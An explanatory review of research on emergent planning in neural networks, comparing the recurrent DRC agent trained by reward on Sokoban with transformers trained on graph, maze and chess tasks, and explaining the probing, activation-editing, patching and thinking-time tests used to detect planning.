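# Transformers and recurrent reinforcement-learning agents as routes to emergent planning

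## The two kinds of network and the puzzles they are tested on

A neural network shows emergent planning when it learns to work out a sequence of future actions before taking the first one, without anyone having built in a planning procedure. The question is whether a network can learn to plan internally from reward alone or from right answers alone, and which is more likely to work. Most of the evidence comes from recurrent networks that learn a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error, and from transformers, the design behind today's language models, that learn to predict answers, moves or text.

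In the best-known game-playing programs, the programmers built in the planning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which was given the rules of the game and a tree search. The search plays out many possible continuations before each move, using a neural network to pick the promising ones. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learned its own model of the game instead of being given the rules, but still had a built-in tree search.

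Networks that might plan emergently have no explicit planning code. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether an agent could still count as planning without an explicit model or a search program. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same question by examining the agent's internals.

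### Transformers and recurrent networks

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers according to its weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a way of processing sequences without recurrence. The input arrives as a row of positions, each holding one token: a word, say, or a square of a board. Positions exchange information through an operation called attention. Each position produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a position's query with the keys of all positions by taking dot products, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and hands the position a weighted average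 of the values. In matrix form,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where d_k is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. After that, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and the next layer begins.

The original transformer had six such layers in its encoder, which processes the input, and six in its decoder, which generates the output. Later models have many more, but the designer fixes the number before training, and each layer normally has its own weights. A transformer can therefore combine information from distant parts of its input in a single layer, but its number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another in a forward pass. If finding a route requires following links in sequence, and each layer can follow only a limited number, then a long enough route will need more layers than the model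 has.

Language models can get around the limits of a single forward pass by writing out their reasoning. They produce one token, add it to the input and run again, so every token gets a new forward pass. People can read at least part of a plan written this way. A plan is harder to read when it forms inside the forward pass, before any of it appears in the output.

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a set of activations that it carries from one step to the next. At step t it computes

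h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the new input, h_{t−1} is the state left over from the step before, and f is the same function with the same weights every time. Over a hundred steps the network applies f a hundred times, each time to its own earlier result, so its chain of operations grows with the length of the task. Vaswani and colleagues objected to recurrence mainly on grounds of speed: each state has to wait for the previous one, so training can't process all the positions of a sequence at once.

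Researchers usually give an agent a recurrent network to provide memory. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents recurrence as a remedy for when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, since the hidden state can summarise what it saw earlier. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent sees the whole board at every step, so this reason doesn't apply. If carrying the hidden state between steps still helps, it's probably because the agent can continue a computation from one step to the next. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, give the example of an agent walking through a corridor, which can keep refining a plan while it has nothing difficult to decide.

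Anokhin and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of recurrence that are often conflated. A network can carry its state across successive steps while new inputs arrive, or it can apply the same layers several times to one input before answering. Looped transformers do the second and need not carry state from one input to the next. Guez and colleagues' recurrent agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), does both. It runs its stack of convolutional recurrent layers several times per move and keeps its state between moves.

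### Right answers and rewards

In supervised training, the network receives an input and a target output, such as the correct path through a maze or a strong player's move. Each update adjusts the weights slightly to make that output more probable. Next-token prediction is supervised in the same sense, although the targets come from the text itself and Murphy, like many others, calls it self-supervised.

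Reinforcement learning has no targets of this kind. An agent observes its environment, picks an action according to its policy (a rule that gives each available action a probability) and receives a number, the reward. Training aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number no greater than one, can make later rewards count for less. In Sokoban, Guez and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and subtracted 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. Nobody tells the agent which push was good, and the largest reward may arrive dozens of moves after the push that made it possible.

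Reinforcement learning is model-free when it adjusts the policy, or an estimate of future reward, directly from experience. Schrittwieser and colleagues contrast this with model-based methods, which first build a model of the environment (what state follows each action, and what reward comes with it) and then plan with that model. The DRC outputs a policy and a value, meaning a prediction of the reward still to come. Its training changes the policy in proportion to

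(g − v) ∇ log π(a),

where g estimates the return that followed action a, v is the return the network had predicted, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which the weights must move to make a more probable. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely, and disappointing ones become less likely.

The label "model-free" describes the training procedure, and a network can learn things that its training procedure doesn't contain. Nothing in the update above prevents the weights from encoding how boxes move, or a way of trying out pushes in advance, though it doesn't directly encourage either.

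Even before looking at any evidence, there are reasons to expect planning from both kinds of training, though neither argument seems decisive. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so foresight helps in a puzzle where one careless move can make it unsolvable, and the agent's practice includes the consequences of its own mistakes. But an agent can also earn reward with a large enough set of good reflexes. Supervised learning can pass on the products of planning more directly. If the targets are moves that an expert found by searching, a network that must match them on unfamiliar positions may learn something like search, because little else would work. But if a shortcut gets most of the targets right, training does little to encourage anything deeper.

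### Sokoban and path-finding

Sokoban is a puzzle played on a grid of walls and open squares. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square further if the square beyond the box is free. The agent cannot pull a box or push two at once. It solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

Because the agent cannot pull boxes, some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner is stuck, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a long wall can slide along the wall but not away from it, so the level is lost if no target lies along that stretch, even though the agent may keep moving for many more steps. The order of pushes also matters, since a box left on the nearest target may block the only corridor to the next one. An agent that considers only the square in front of it will not recognize any of these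 mistakes. A simple learned rule against corners would avoid the most obvious traps without any planning, but avoiding the traps that depend on order requires taking some account of where the other boxes will have to go later.

Bush and colleagues point out that Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem. That result applies to boards of any size, but the boards actually used are small.

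Most of them come from Boxoban, a set of levels that Guez and colleagues generated and released, with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. (Bush and colleagues describe an 8×8 grid, presumably because they leave off the outer ring of wall.) The levels come in three grades:

- **Unfiltered** levels come straight from the random generator, with 900,000 for training and 100,000 for testing.
- **Medium** levels number 450,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a small DRC, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts.
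- **Hard** levels number 3,332. Each one defeated a larger DRC ten times, after that network had trained on a mixture of the easier grades.

The grades therefore measure how difficult the puzzles are for one family of networks, and may not reflect their difficulty for a different architecture. They don't directly measure the length of the shortest solution.

Much of the work on transformers uses a simpler task, finding a path through a graph. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them, like towns joined by roads. The network is given a list of the edges, a start node and a goal node, and has to produce a path from start to goal, or just the next node along it. Mazes are graphs too, with a node for each open square and an edge between neighbouring squares. Foresight matters where the path forks. If three edges leave the start, the three neighbouring nodes may look exactly alike,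 and the information about which one leads to the goal lies several edges further on. A network that reliably chooses correctly on new graphs must somehow use that information when it picks the first step.

Sokoban is also a path-finding problem, but its graph is not given in the input. Each node is a complete arrangement of the agent and boxes, and an agent and four boxes can be arranged on 64 open squares in about 38 million ways. A Sokoban agent has to work out what a push would lead to, whereas a graph transformer can read every available move from its input. The Sokoban agent also sees the new board after each action before choosing the next, while a graph transformer typically receives one problem and writes out one answer.

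### Four combinations of architecture and training

The two architectures and two kinds of training give four combinations. The most familiar systems are the DRC, which is recurrent and learns from reward, and the transformers that learn from correct answers to graph and maze problems. Researchers have also built the other two combinations, which get less attention. Some recurrent maze solvers apply one block of layers repeatedly to a picture of a maze and learn from pictures with the solution marked. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC networks to imitate an expert Sokoban player. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) used reward to train a transformer on Sokoban and several other tasks.

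| | Reward | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurrent network** | The DRC of Guez and colleagues, on Sokoban | Recurrent maze solvers; the DRC as an imitator of an expert |
| **Transformer** | The Looped Actor of Rusch and colleagues, on Sokoban and other tasks | Graph and maze transformers; Leela Chess Zero (mixed case) |

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, does not fit neatly into a table that separates supervised learning from reinforcement learning. Its transformer learns to match the moves that a tree search preferred in self-play games, so the training is supervised in form, but the targets come from reinforcement learning. Large language models also combine the two, since developers commonly train them on text and then on reward.

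The rows are not cleanly separated either. Looped Actor is a transformer, but it runs one shared block up to 16 times on the same board, stopping once its action probabilities settle. It carries nothing over to the next move. Anokhin and colleagues used ordinary text to train a transformer that does carry a state from each token to the next. Whether to call these networks recurrent is partly a matter of taste. It is more useful to ask whether a network applies the same weights repeatedly to one input and whether it carries a state forward. How information travels across the board also matters, because attention links any two squares directly, while a convolution links only nearby squares.

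The well-known comparison, between the DRC and the graph and maze transformers, lies on the diagonal of the table, so the architecture, training signal and task all differ at once. If the DRC planned and some graph transformer did not, the reason could be recurrence, reward, or the fact that short-sighted moves lead to failure in Sokoban in a way that they do not on a list of edges. The opposite finding would be just as hard to interpret.

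To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare agents that differ only in architecture or only in training signal. Rusch and colleagues trained both Looped Actor and a version of the DRC by reward on the same levels, so a difference between the two suggests an effect of architecture. However, they removed the DRC's memory between moves, which is part of what makes it recurrent. The imitating DRC and the reward-trained DRC share a design and a puzzle, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the training signal, though their training data also differ. Guez and colleagues collected the imitation data by running the expert, and a competent expert seldom ruins a level. An agent learning from reward ruins many, especially early on, so it trains on boards that the imitator hardly ever sees.

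## Deciding what counts as planning and how to test for it

Researchers define planning in neural networks differently. Some judge whether a network plans by its behavior. Others look inside the network, and they disagree about how much they would have to find there.

### Competing standards

Guez and colleagues judged the DRC by its behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think. Sokoban has too many possible boards for an agent to learn a response to each one, but an agent that can work out the consequences of its actions mainly has to learn how the game works, which is usually easier. Extra thinking time helps to identify planning because it would not improve the play of an agent that acts purely on reflex.

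Guez and colleagues chose this approach because many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model of the environment, and they didn't want to rule out a deep network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. This example fits awkwardly with their own criteria, though. An ordinary feed-forward network gives the same answer however long it is shown the same board, so a perfect imitator of that kind would not benefit from extra thinking time. The three properties are probably better treated as symptoms of planning than as a definition, because as a definition they would admit any mechanism that produces the right behaviour and exclude a genuine planner that learns slowly.

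Bush and colleagues define planning by an agent's internal process. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This is close to older definitions in classical AI, which treats planning as finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and in neuroscience, which describes it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually add that the agent must consult a model of the environment. Bush and colleagues drop that condition and let the agent predict consequences by any means. Their definition excludes an agent that used a model during training to improve its learned responses and now acts on those responses alone.

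Evaluation is the hardest of these conditions to establish. If a plan changes when it runs into an obstacle, the network may have predicted that the plan would fail, or a later computation may have overwritten the plan without evaluating it.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separated having a plan from searching for one. They call a plan causally represented if it meets two conditions. A simple model m, such as a linear classifier, must predict the agent's later actions from its present activations:

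a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) for k > t,

where z_t is the network's state now, s_k is a possible later state of the environment, and a_k is the action taken there. The relation must also survive tampering, so that changing z_t changes the later actions in the way m predicts. Search requires more. The network has to generate several plans, which may be partial, predict their outcomes and select the one with the highest value.

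An agent can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a Sokoban agent has memorised several thousand layouts, each with a route. On a new board, it finds the layout that looks most similar, copies the stored route into its hidden state and follows it. A researcher could read the route fifty moves ahead, and could send the agent elsewhere by editing the route. The agent therefore has a causally represented plan. But it never checks whether the route works on the current board, and will push a box into a corner if the route leads there. It therefore isn't planning by Bush and colleagues' standard, and it isn't searching either.

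In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) made the more modest claim that Leela Chess Zero's network represents future moves and uses them to choose its current one. They call this look-ahead. They examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reported evidence that it considers more than one.

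Look-ahead is a permissive standard. A network might learn a three-move combination as a single pattern, in which the square needed for the third move helps to identify the first. It would then use information about a future move without any general ability to work out the consequences of moves. Some would call this pattern recognition rather than look-ahead, but there may be no sharp line between recognizing a rich enough pattern and doing a short calculation.

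Language models pose a further problem, because their later words can be predictable even without planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, yet counting takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. A model that represents "accountant" in advance should write "an" rather than "a" before it. By contrast, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" early, but it would write "is" next in any case.

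*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation in a similar way. An improvising model writes a line of verse word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. Neither work's definition of planning requires the model to compare possible endings, so both definitions are closer to look-ahead than to planning in Bush and colleagues' sense.

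It therefore helps to keep four terms apart:

- A *plan* is a sequence of future actions that a network represents before taking them.
- *Internal planning* is choosing an action by forming a plan inside the network, evaluating its consequences and being guided by it.
- *Search* is planning that generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and selects among them.
- *Look-ahead* is representing and using a future move or state when choosing the present one.

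In these terms, the agent with the memorised routes has a plan but doesn't plan.

None of the four mentions an architecture, and a fair test shouldn't either. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks Bush and colleagues' findings into a checklist. Some items, such as revising a route that turns out to be infeasible, could apply to any network. Another is that the plan sits in the cell states of ConvLSTM layers. Transformers don't have these layers, so failing this item wouldn't show that a transformer doesn't plan.

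### Giving the network more computation

The easiest test needs no access to the network's activations. The tester shows the agent the same board for several steps and ignores the actions it chooses, while its hidden state keeps updating. Then the agent plays normally, and the tester compares its success rate with that of an agent that had no pause. For a DRC with three ticks per step, five of these thinking steps add fifteen ticks. With a looped transformer, the tester can run more loops on the same input. The test has no direct equivalent for an ordinary transformer, whose depth is fixed.

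A heuristic can look like foresight. A recurrent agent may start each level with an empty hidden state, and a few extra steps of computation might only let information about a distant wall spread through its convolutions, which would help the agent whether or not it plans. Improvement from extra steps is more persuasive evidence of planning if it is concentrated on levels where an obvious early push ruins the puzzle. An agent that doesn't improve may still be planning, since it may already finish in the time it normally has.

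### Reading a plan with a linear probe

To find out whether a plan exists inside the network, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. They run the agent for many episodes, record its activations and label them with what the agent went on to do. Bush and colleagues labelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it wouldn't. They did the same for the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. A linear probe gives each class k a score,

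l_k = w_k · g,

where g is a list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and picks the class with the highest score. Their smallest probe saw only the 32 activations belonging to one square. With five classes it had 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself.

Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead of plain accuracy, which would have been misleading because the agent never visits most squares and a probe could score well by always predicting "never". The F1 score for a class combines the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, weighting every class equally. A one-square probe that predicted the agent's movements from the raw board instead of the activations had an F1 score of 0.90 on "never" but zero on three of the four directions, so its macro F1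 comes to only about 0.23.

They needed the raw-board probe as a baseline because a probe can compute the answer itself. A powerful enough probe could solve a maze from a picture of it, and so would seem to find the solution in any network that preserved the picture. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy means little without a baseline, since an expressive probe can recover anything computable from the input. Jenner and colleagues guarded against this by training the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe reached 15% accuracy on that copy and 92% on the trained network.

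Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another check. They train the probe a second time on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a large probe scores 95% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, while a small probe scores 90% and 30%. The small probe is less accurate but provides better evidence, because its selectivity is 60 points rather than 10. Hewitt and Liang found that probes for parts of speech were about as accurate on a random representation as on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, but were much more selective on the ELMo layer.

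A negative result from a linear probe shows only that the information isn't there in linear form. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. They concluded that they had falsified this hypothesis because linear probes did only slightly better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. The agent could still store the list nonlinearly, though this seems unlikely when it represents directions square by square so clearly.

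Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews evidence that probes can detect properties that make no difference to the network's task. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models on rhyming couplets. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families, but only one model relied on the information there, while the others relied on the earlier rhyming word. The line break may pick up the rhyme just because the model's attention passes over it.

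### Editing the activations

A causal intervention addresses this gap. The researcher edits the activations so that the probe reads a different plan, then watches whether the agent follows it. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for "push up", the probe's reading is h·p. Taufeeque and colleagues look for the smallest edit that raises this reading to at least a chosen level α. The solution is

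h' = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p),

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights in p.

Suppose that p = (2, 0), h = (1, 3) and α = 10. The reading h·p is 2, which is 8 too low. Adding one copy of p raises the reading by ‖p‖² = 4, so the formula adds 2p. The edited activations are (5, 3), and the new reading is 10. The second activation stays the same because its probe weight is zero. If the reading had already been 12, the formula would have changed nothing.

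Bush and colleagues used a simpler edit, g' = g + w, which adds the probe's weights once. In the example, it would raise the reading only to 6. Because it adds the same amount everywhere, it may be too weak on one square and stronger than needed on another. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the readings for the competing directions to zero, and report that they needed the more precise method to see effects on hard levels.

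Algebra guarantees the probe's new reading, so only what the agent does next counts as evidence. However, a large edit can break the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a high α could make the agent act at random, while a low one might have no effect. An agent acting at random will sometimes do what the researcher hoped for, so Bush and colleagues repeated their edits with random vectors of similar size. In the first layer, the random vectors sent the agent along the intended detour about a third of the time, compared with 95% for the trained probe's vectors.

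The score also depends on what counts as success. Taufeeque and colleagues' best probe succeeded 49% of the time on average, but 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted success in any of them. They used the looser rule because the agent tended to resist edits that would have trapped a box. This resistance may be a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, but it makes a single success rate hard to interpret.

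### Patching in activations from another run

In activation patching, which needs no probe, the researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one that differs in some important detail, then repeats the clean run with one component's activations replaced by those from the corrupted run. If the output changes a lot, that component carried information the network was using. Ma and Rui did this with couplets. They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem that had a different rhyme, then checked whether the second line switched to the new rhyme.

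In chess, Jenner and colleagues patched one square of the board at a time and measured the change in the log-odds of the best move, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability the network gives that move. A fall of 2 lowers P from 50% to about 12%. If patching the square where a piece will land two moves later lowers the log-odds much more than patching other squares, the network is plausibly using that future move.

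The corrupted input determines what the test can detect. If the corrupted board differs too much from the original, almost every component will seem important. Jenner and colleagues made many small changes to each position and kept those that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected that of a smaller, weaker version of the network. Both networks should share simple heuristics, so this selection favours changes that affect what else the stronger one does.

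Heuristics can't be ruled out altogether, because a stronger network may just know subtler patterns. A square can also matter because of the current position, for example if a piece already there is under attack. Patched activations come from a real run, so they are less likely to break the network than an arbitrary edit, but combining them with the rest of the clean run may create a state that the network never normally produces.

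An agent can pass this test and still choose a bad move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied chess puzzles that Leela's middle layers solve but its final output gets wrong. Patching showed that future moves in the correct solution still had a causal effect. A purely behavioural test would have missed this look-ahead because later layers overrode its result.

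### Recovering the algorithm from the weights

The most demanding method is to explain how the weights build the plan. In a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, for example, some activations might mark where boxes will move right, and some weights might copy each mark one square further along at every tick, extending a route across the board. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found weights of this kind in the DRC. An explanation at this level applies to untested boards and makes predictions. For instance, they also found weights through which competing directions suppress each other. Removing those weights should leave two equally good routes active, and it did on a board where they tried it.

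They also criticise the earlier probes for giving weight to activations that merely correlate with the plan. Editing activations they identified directly, without a probe, raised the success rate from 21% to 53% for the agent's own movements, but only from 82.5% to 86% for the boxes, so the criticism seems to apply mainly to the agent probe.

Researchers using this method risk mistaking a tidy description of part of the network for a description of the whole. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the DRC's hidden state, each of which is a separate map of the board, and some of the clean patterns they show are averages over many sets of weights. Their account is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but the network may also use others.

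In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC doesn't search, partly because they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. The later work reopens the question by suggesting that the strength of a route's activations partly serves as such a value, since obstacles weaken a route and the network selects the stronger of two routes. But these activations don't reflect the penalty for each step, as a proper estimate of future reward would. The network tends to select shorter routes because they connect to the target sooner. Whether this is search depends on whether "selecting the plan with the highest value" requires the network to compute a value for each plan, or only to behave as if it had.

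## Testing whether extra thinking time helps a recurrent agent

The DRC suits the thinking-time test because it can keep computing while the board stays the same. Guez and colleagues built it entirely from standard neural-network parts.

### How the DRC works

At each environment step t, a small convolutional encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, i_t. The core of the network is a stack of D ConvLSTM layers. Each layer has a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates it using 3×3 convolutions, so a square's new values depend on that square and its eight neighbours.

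Gates control how much of the memory survives each update. For every number in a layer's memory,

c_new = F · c_old + I · u,  h = O · tanh(c_new),

where c is the cell state (the memory itself), u is a candidate new value, h is the layer's output, and F, I and O are gates between 0 and 1 that the layer computes afresh each time. When F is near 1 and I is near 0, the old value survives almost unchanged. A half-finished plan could therefore persist while the agent moves.

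The network runs the whole stack N times before each action. Each run is called a tick:

s_{t,0} = s_{t−1}
s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n−1}) for n = 1, …, N
s_t = s_{t,N}

Here s contains the cell states and outputs of all the layers, and f is one pass through the stack. Each layer has its own weights, which it reuses on every tick. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks, so a new board goes through nine layers of computation before the agent acts. The first tick of each step continues from the previous step's final state, which is why a pause can help.

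Guez and colleagues also added shortcuts. Every layer receives i_t directly on every tick, and the top layer's output goes back to the bottom layer on the next tick. A third shortcut, pool-and-inject, takes the mean and maximum of each of a layer's 32 maps over the whole board, transforms them linearly and passes the result to every square. Without it, information would cross the board one square per convolution. These additions were not essential. A DRC without pool-and-inject learned more slowly at first but reached the same score, and one without the top-to-bottom connection ended up slightly worse and less consistent.

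After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's output with i_t and passes the result through 256 hidden units to a policy head and a value head. In this actor-critic arrangement, the policy is the actor and the value is the critic, which is used to evaluate each action during training.

The training system, IMPALA, runs about 200 copies of the agent in parallel and sends their experience to a central learner. The copies play with slightly outdated weights, so the learner reweights their experience to correct for this. It traces errors back through only 20 steps of the hidden state, although many solutions are longer. For rewards beyond those 20 steps, the learner uses the value head's prediction at the end of the window instead. A push can therefore get credit for a reward 40 steps later, but only if the value head has learned to rate promising positions highly.

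### Comparison with agents that have built-in planning

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with networks whose designers had built in the structure of a planning algorithm. I2A simulates possible futures with a learned model and feeds the results to its policy. ATreeC arranges its computation as a search tree. VIN repeatedly updates the value of each location from the values of its neighbours, as a classical planning method called value iteration does. On unfiltered test levels, the results were:

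| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The comparison is a little uneven. I2A's developers had reported 90% under somewhat different training conditions, and VIN had about 62,500 weights, against more than a million for the DRC. VIN also did much better at plain navigation, the task it was designed for. On a 32×32 grid with obstacles, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC, though the DRC was slightly ahead by the end of training. Built-in planning seems to help when it matches the problem. VIN's design is a poor match for Sokoban, where moving one box changes the routes open to the others.

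Explicit search still did better when given plenty of time. A deeper DRC solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of evaluation. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, but took ten hours.

The DRC also generalised well. When Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For the smaller DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, yet its performance fell by 3.5% on levels with seven, while I2A's developers had reported a loss of 34% in the same test. It's hard to see how memorised layouts could do this, but a good set of local rules about walls and boxes might, since such rules apply to any number of boxes.

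### What happens when the agent has to wait

To test whether extra thinking time helps, Guez and colleagues made trained networks do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRCs then solved about 5% more medium levels. An ordinary LSTM, which has a memory but no spatial layout, didn't improve, so recurrence alone doesn't guarantee the benefit.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with a DRC(3,3) trained for 2 billion steps. Their agent had no action for standing still, so they gave it thinking time by feeding it the first board several times. Over 50,000 medium levels, its success rate rose from 76.6% with no pause to 81.3% with six thinking steps, a gain equal to about a fifth of the levels it had been failing. Longer pauses, of up to 16 steps, brought no further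 improvement.

The average combines gains on some levels with losses on others. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. It also found a quicker solution to 19% of levels and a slower one to 5%. In one of the slower cases, the agent went to a different box first and then had to walk back.

Much of the gain seems to come from avoiding hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only after a pause, it put the first three boxes on their targets later than it had without one, and the fourth box earlier. Across all levels, though, it placed every box sooner after a pause. In one example, the agent without a pause first pushed a convenient box one square to the right. After dealing with another box, it could no longer get a third to its target. With six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in a workable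 order. The timing results fit the explanation that pausing prevents short-sighted moves, and they would be harder to explain if the agent merely needed a few steps to warm up its memory.

Bush and colleagues designed levels to bring out this kind of mistake. A box sits next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push the box out of the way instead. Their DRC solved none of 200 such levels without a pause, but it solved the vast majority with one.

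They also varied the length of the corridor in a separate set of 80 levels. To solve at least half the levels of a given length, the agent needed:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The extra time seems to depend on the length of the route rather than on the distance across the board. A corridor of 14 squares has to bend to fit on an 8×8 board, where no square is more than seven squares from another, counting diagonal moves. Nine convolutions in a single step could carry information that far, straight through the walls, so a longer corridor need not delay information about the far box. The dependence on route length fits the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the weights, which extends a route one square at a time.

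### When the effect appears during training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared the agent's success with eight thinking steps and with none throughout training. They found that most of the benefit of extra thinking developed within the first 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the total. At that stage the agent was still mediocre at medium-difficulty levels, and even after 100 million steps it solved only 48% of them.

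After that, the effect depended on difficulty. On hard levels it grew somewhat until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, whereas on medium levels it slowly shrank. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent developed better heuristics for medium levels and became better at taking extra time when a level required it, so a forced pause added less. A simpler reason may be that the agent also had fewer failures left to correct on medium levels. By the end of training, it failed only 23% of them without a pause, compared with 57% of hard levels.

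Bush and colleagues linked the effect to the agent's internal plans. They saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes to decode where the agent would move and push boxes, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than without. Probe accuracy correlated strongly with the number of additional levels solved, and the copies that benefited reliably from the thinking steps were those whose plans the probes could decode well.

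On its own, this correlation is weak evidence that the plans cause the benefit. Almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so any two of its abilities are likely to rise together. The probes' task may also get easier as the agent plays more consistently, because the labels come from its own later behaviour. Bush and colleagues also measured how much more accurate the plan became between the first and fifteenth ticks of the pause, and found that this improvement correlated with the number of extra levels solved. This comparison is more informative because it ties the benefit to what happens during the pause, rather than just to the general quality of the agent's representations, although it is still a correlation across copies of a single agent.

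### Pacing as a way of getting more time

A recurrent agent normally gets some thinking time while it moves, since its hidden state updates with every step. Anokhin and colleagues saw this when they compared recurrent Sokoban agents with two and four layers. At first, the four-layer agent's internal plan included more of the moves it would go on to make, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few environment steps. Planning while moving works well if the first few moves are harmless, but an agent right beside a box may make an irreversible push before its plan is ready.

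Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that their DRC often starts by pacing, their term for walking in a circle back to an earlier position without touching a box. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. Most began in the first five steps, when the plan is least developed and a wrong push can still make the level unsolvable.

Pacing carries a heavy penalty. In their version of the game, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, ten times the penalty in Guez and colleagues' version. Training also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a six-step loop loses the agent 0.6 points directly and reduces the value of every later reward by about 17%. If the loops were useless, two billion steps of training should have removed most of them.

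The agent's plans improve faster during cycles. On hard levels, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used a probe to read the planned box movements and compared steps within cycles to steps at the same point in other episodes. The plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at other times. The plans also grew by about 2.0 squares per step during cycles, compared with 1.4 at other times. However, the plans at the start of a cycle were much worse, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68%. A poor plan has more room to improve, so part of the difference might have appeared even without the cycles. A fairer comparison would match the steps by plan quality as well as by time.

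Replacing the cycles with pauses gives clearer evidence. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle, then made it think for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its moves for at least the next 30 steps were exactly the same as those it had made after the cycle. The median solution to a training level is 30 steps long. In these cases, the time the cycle took mattered, rather than where the agent walked.

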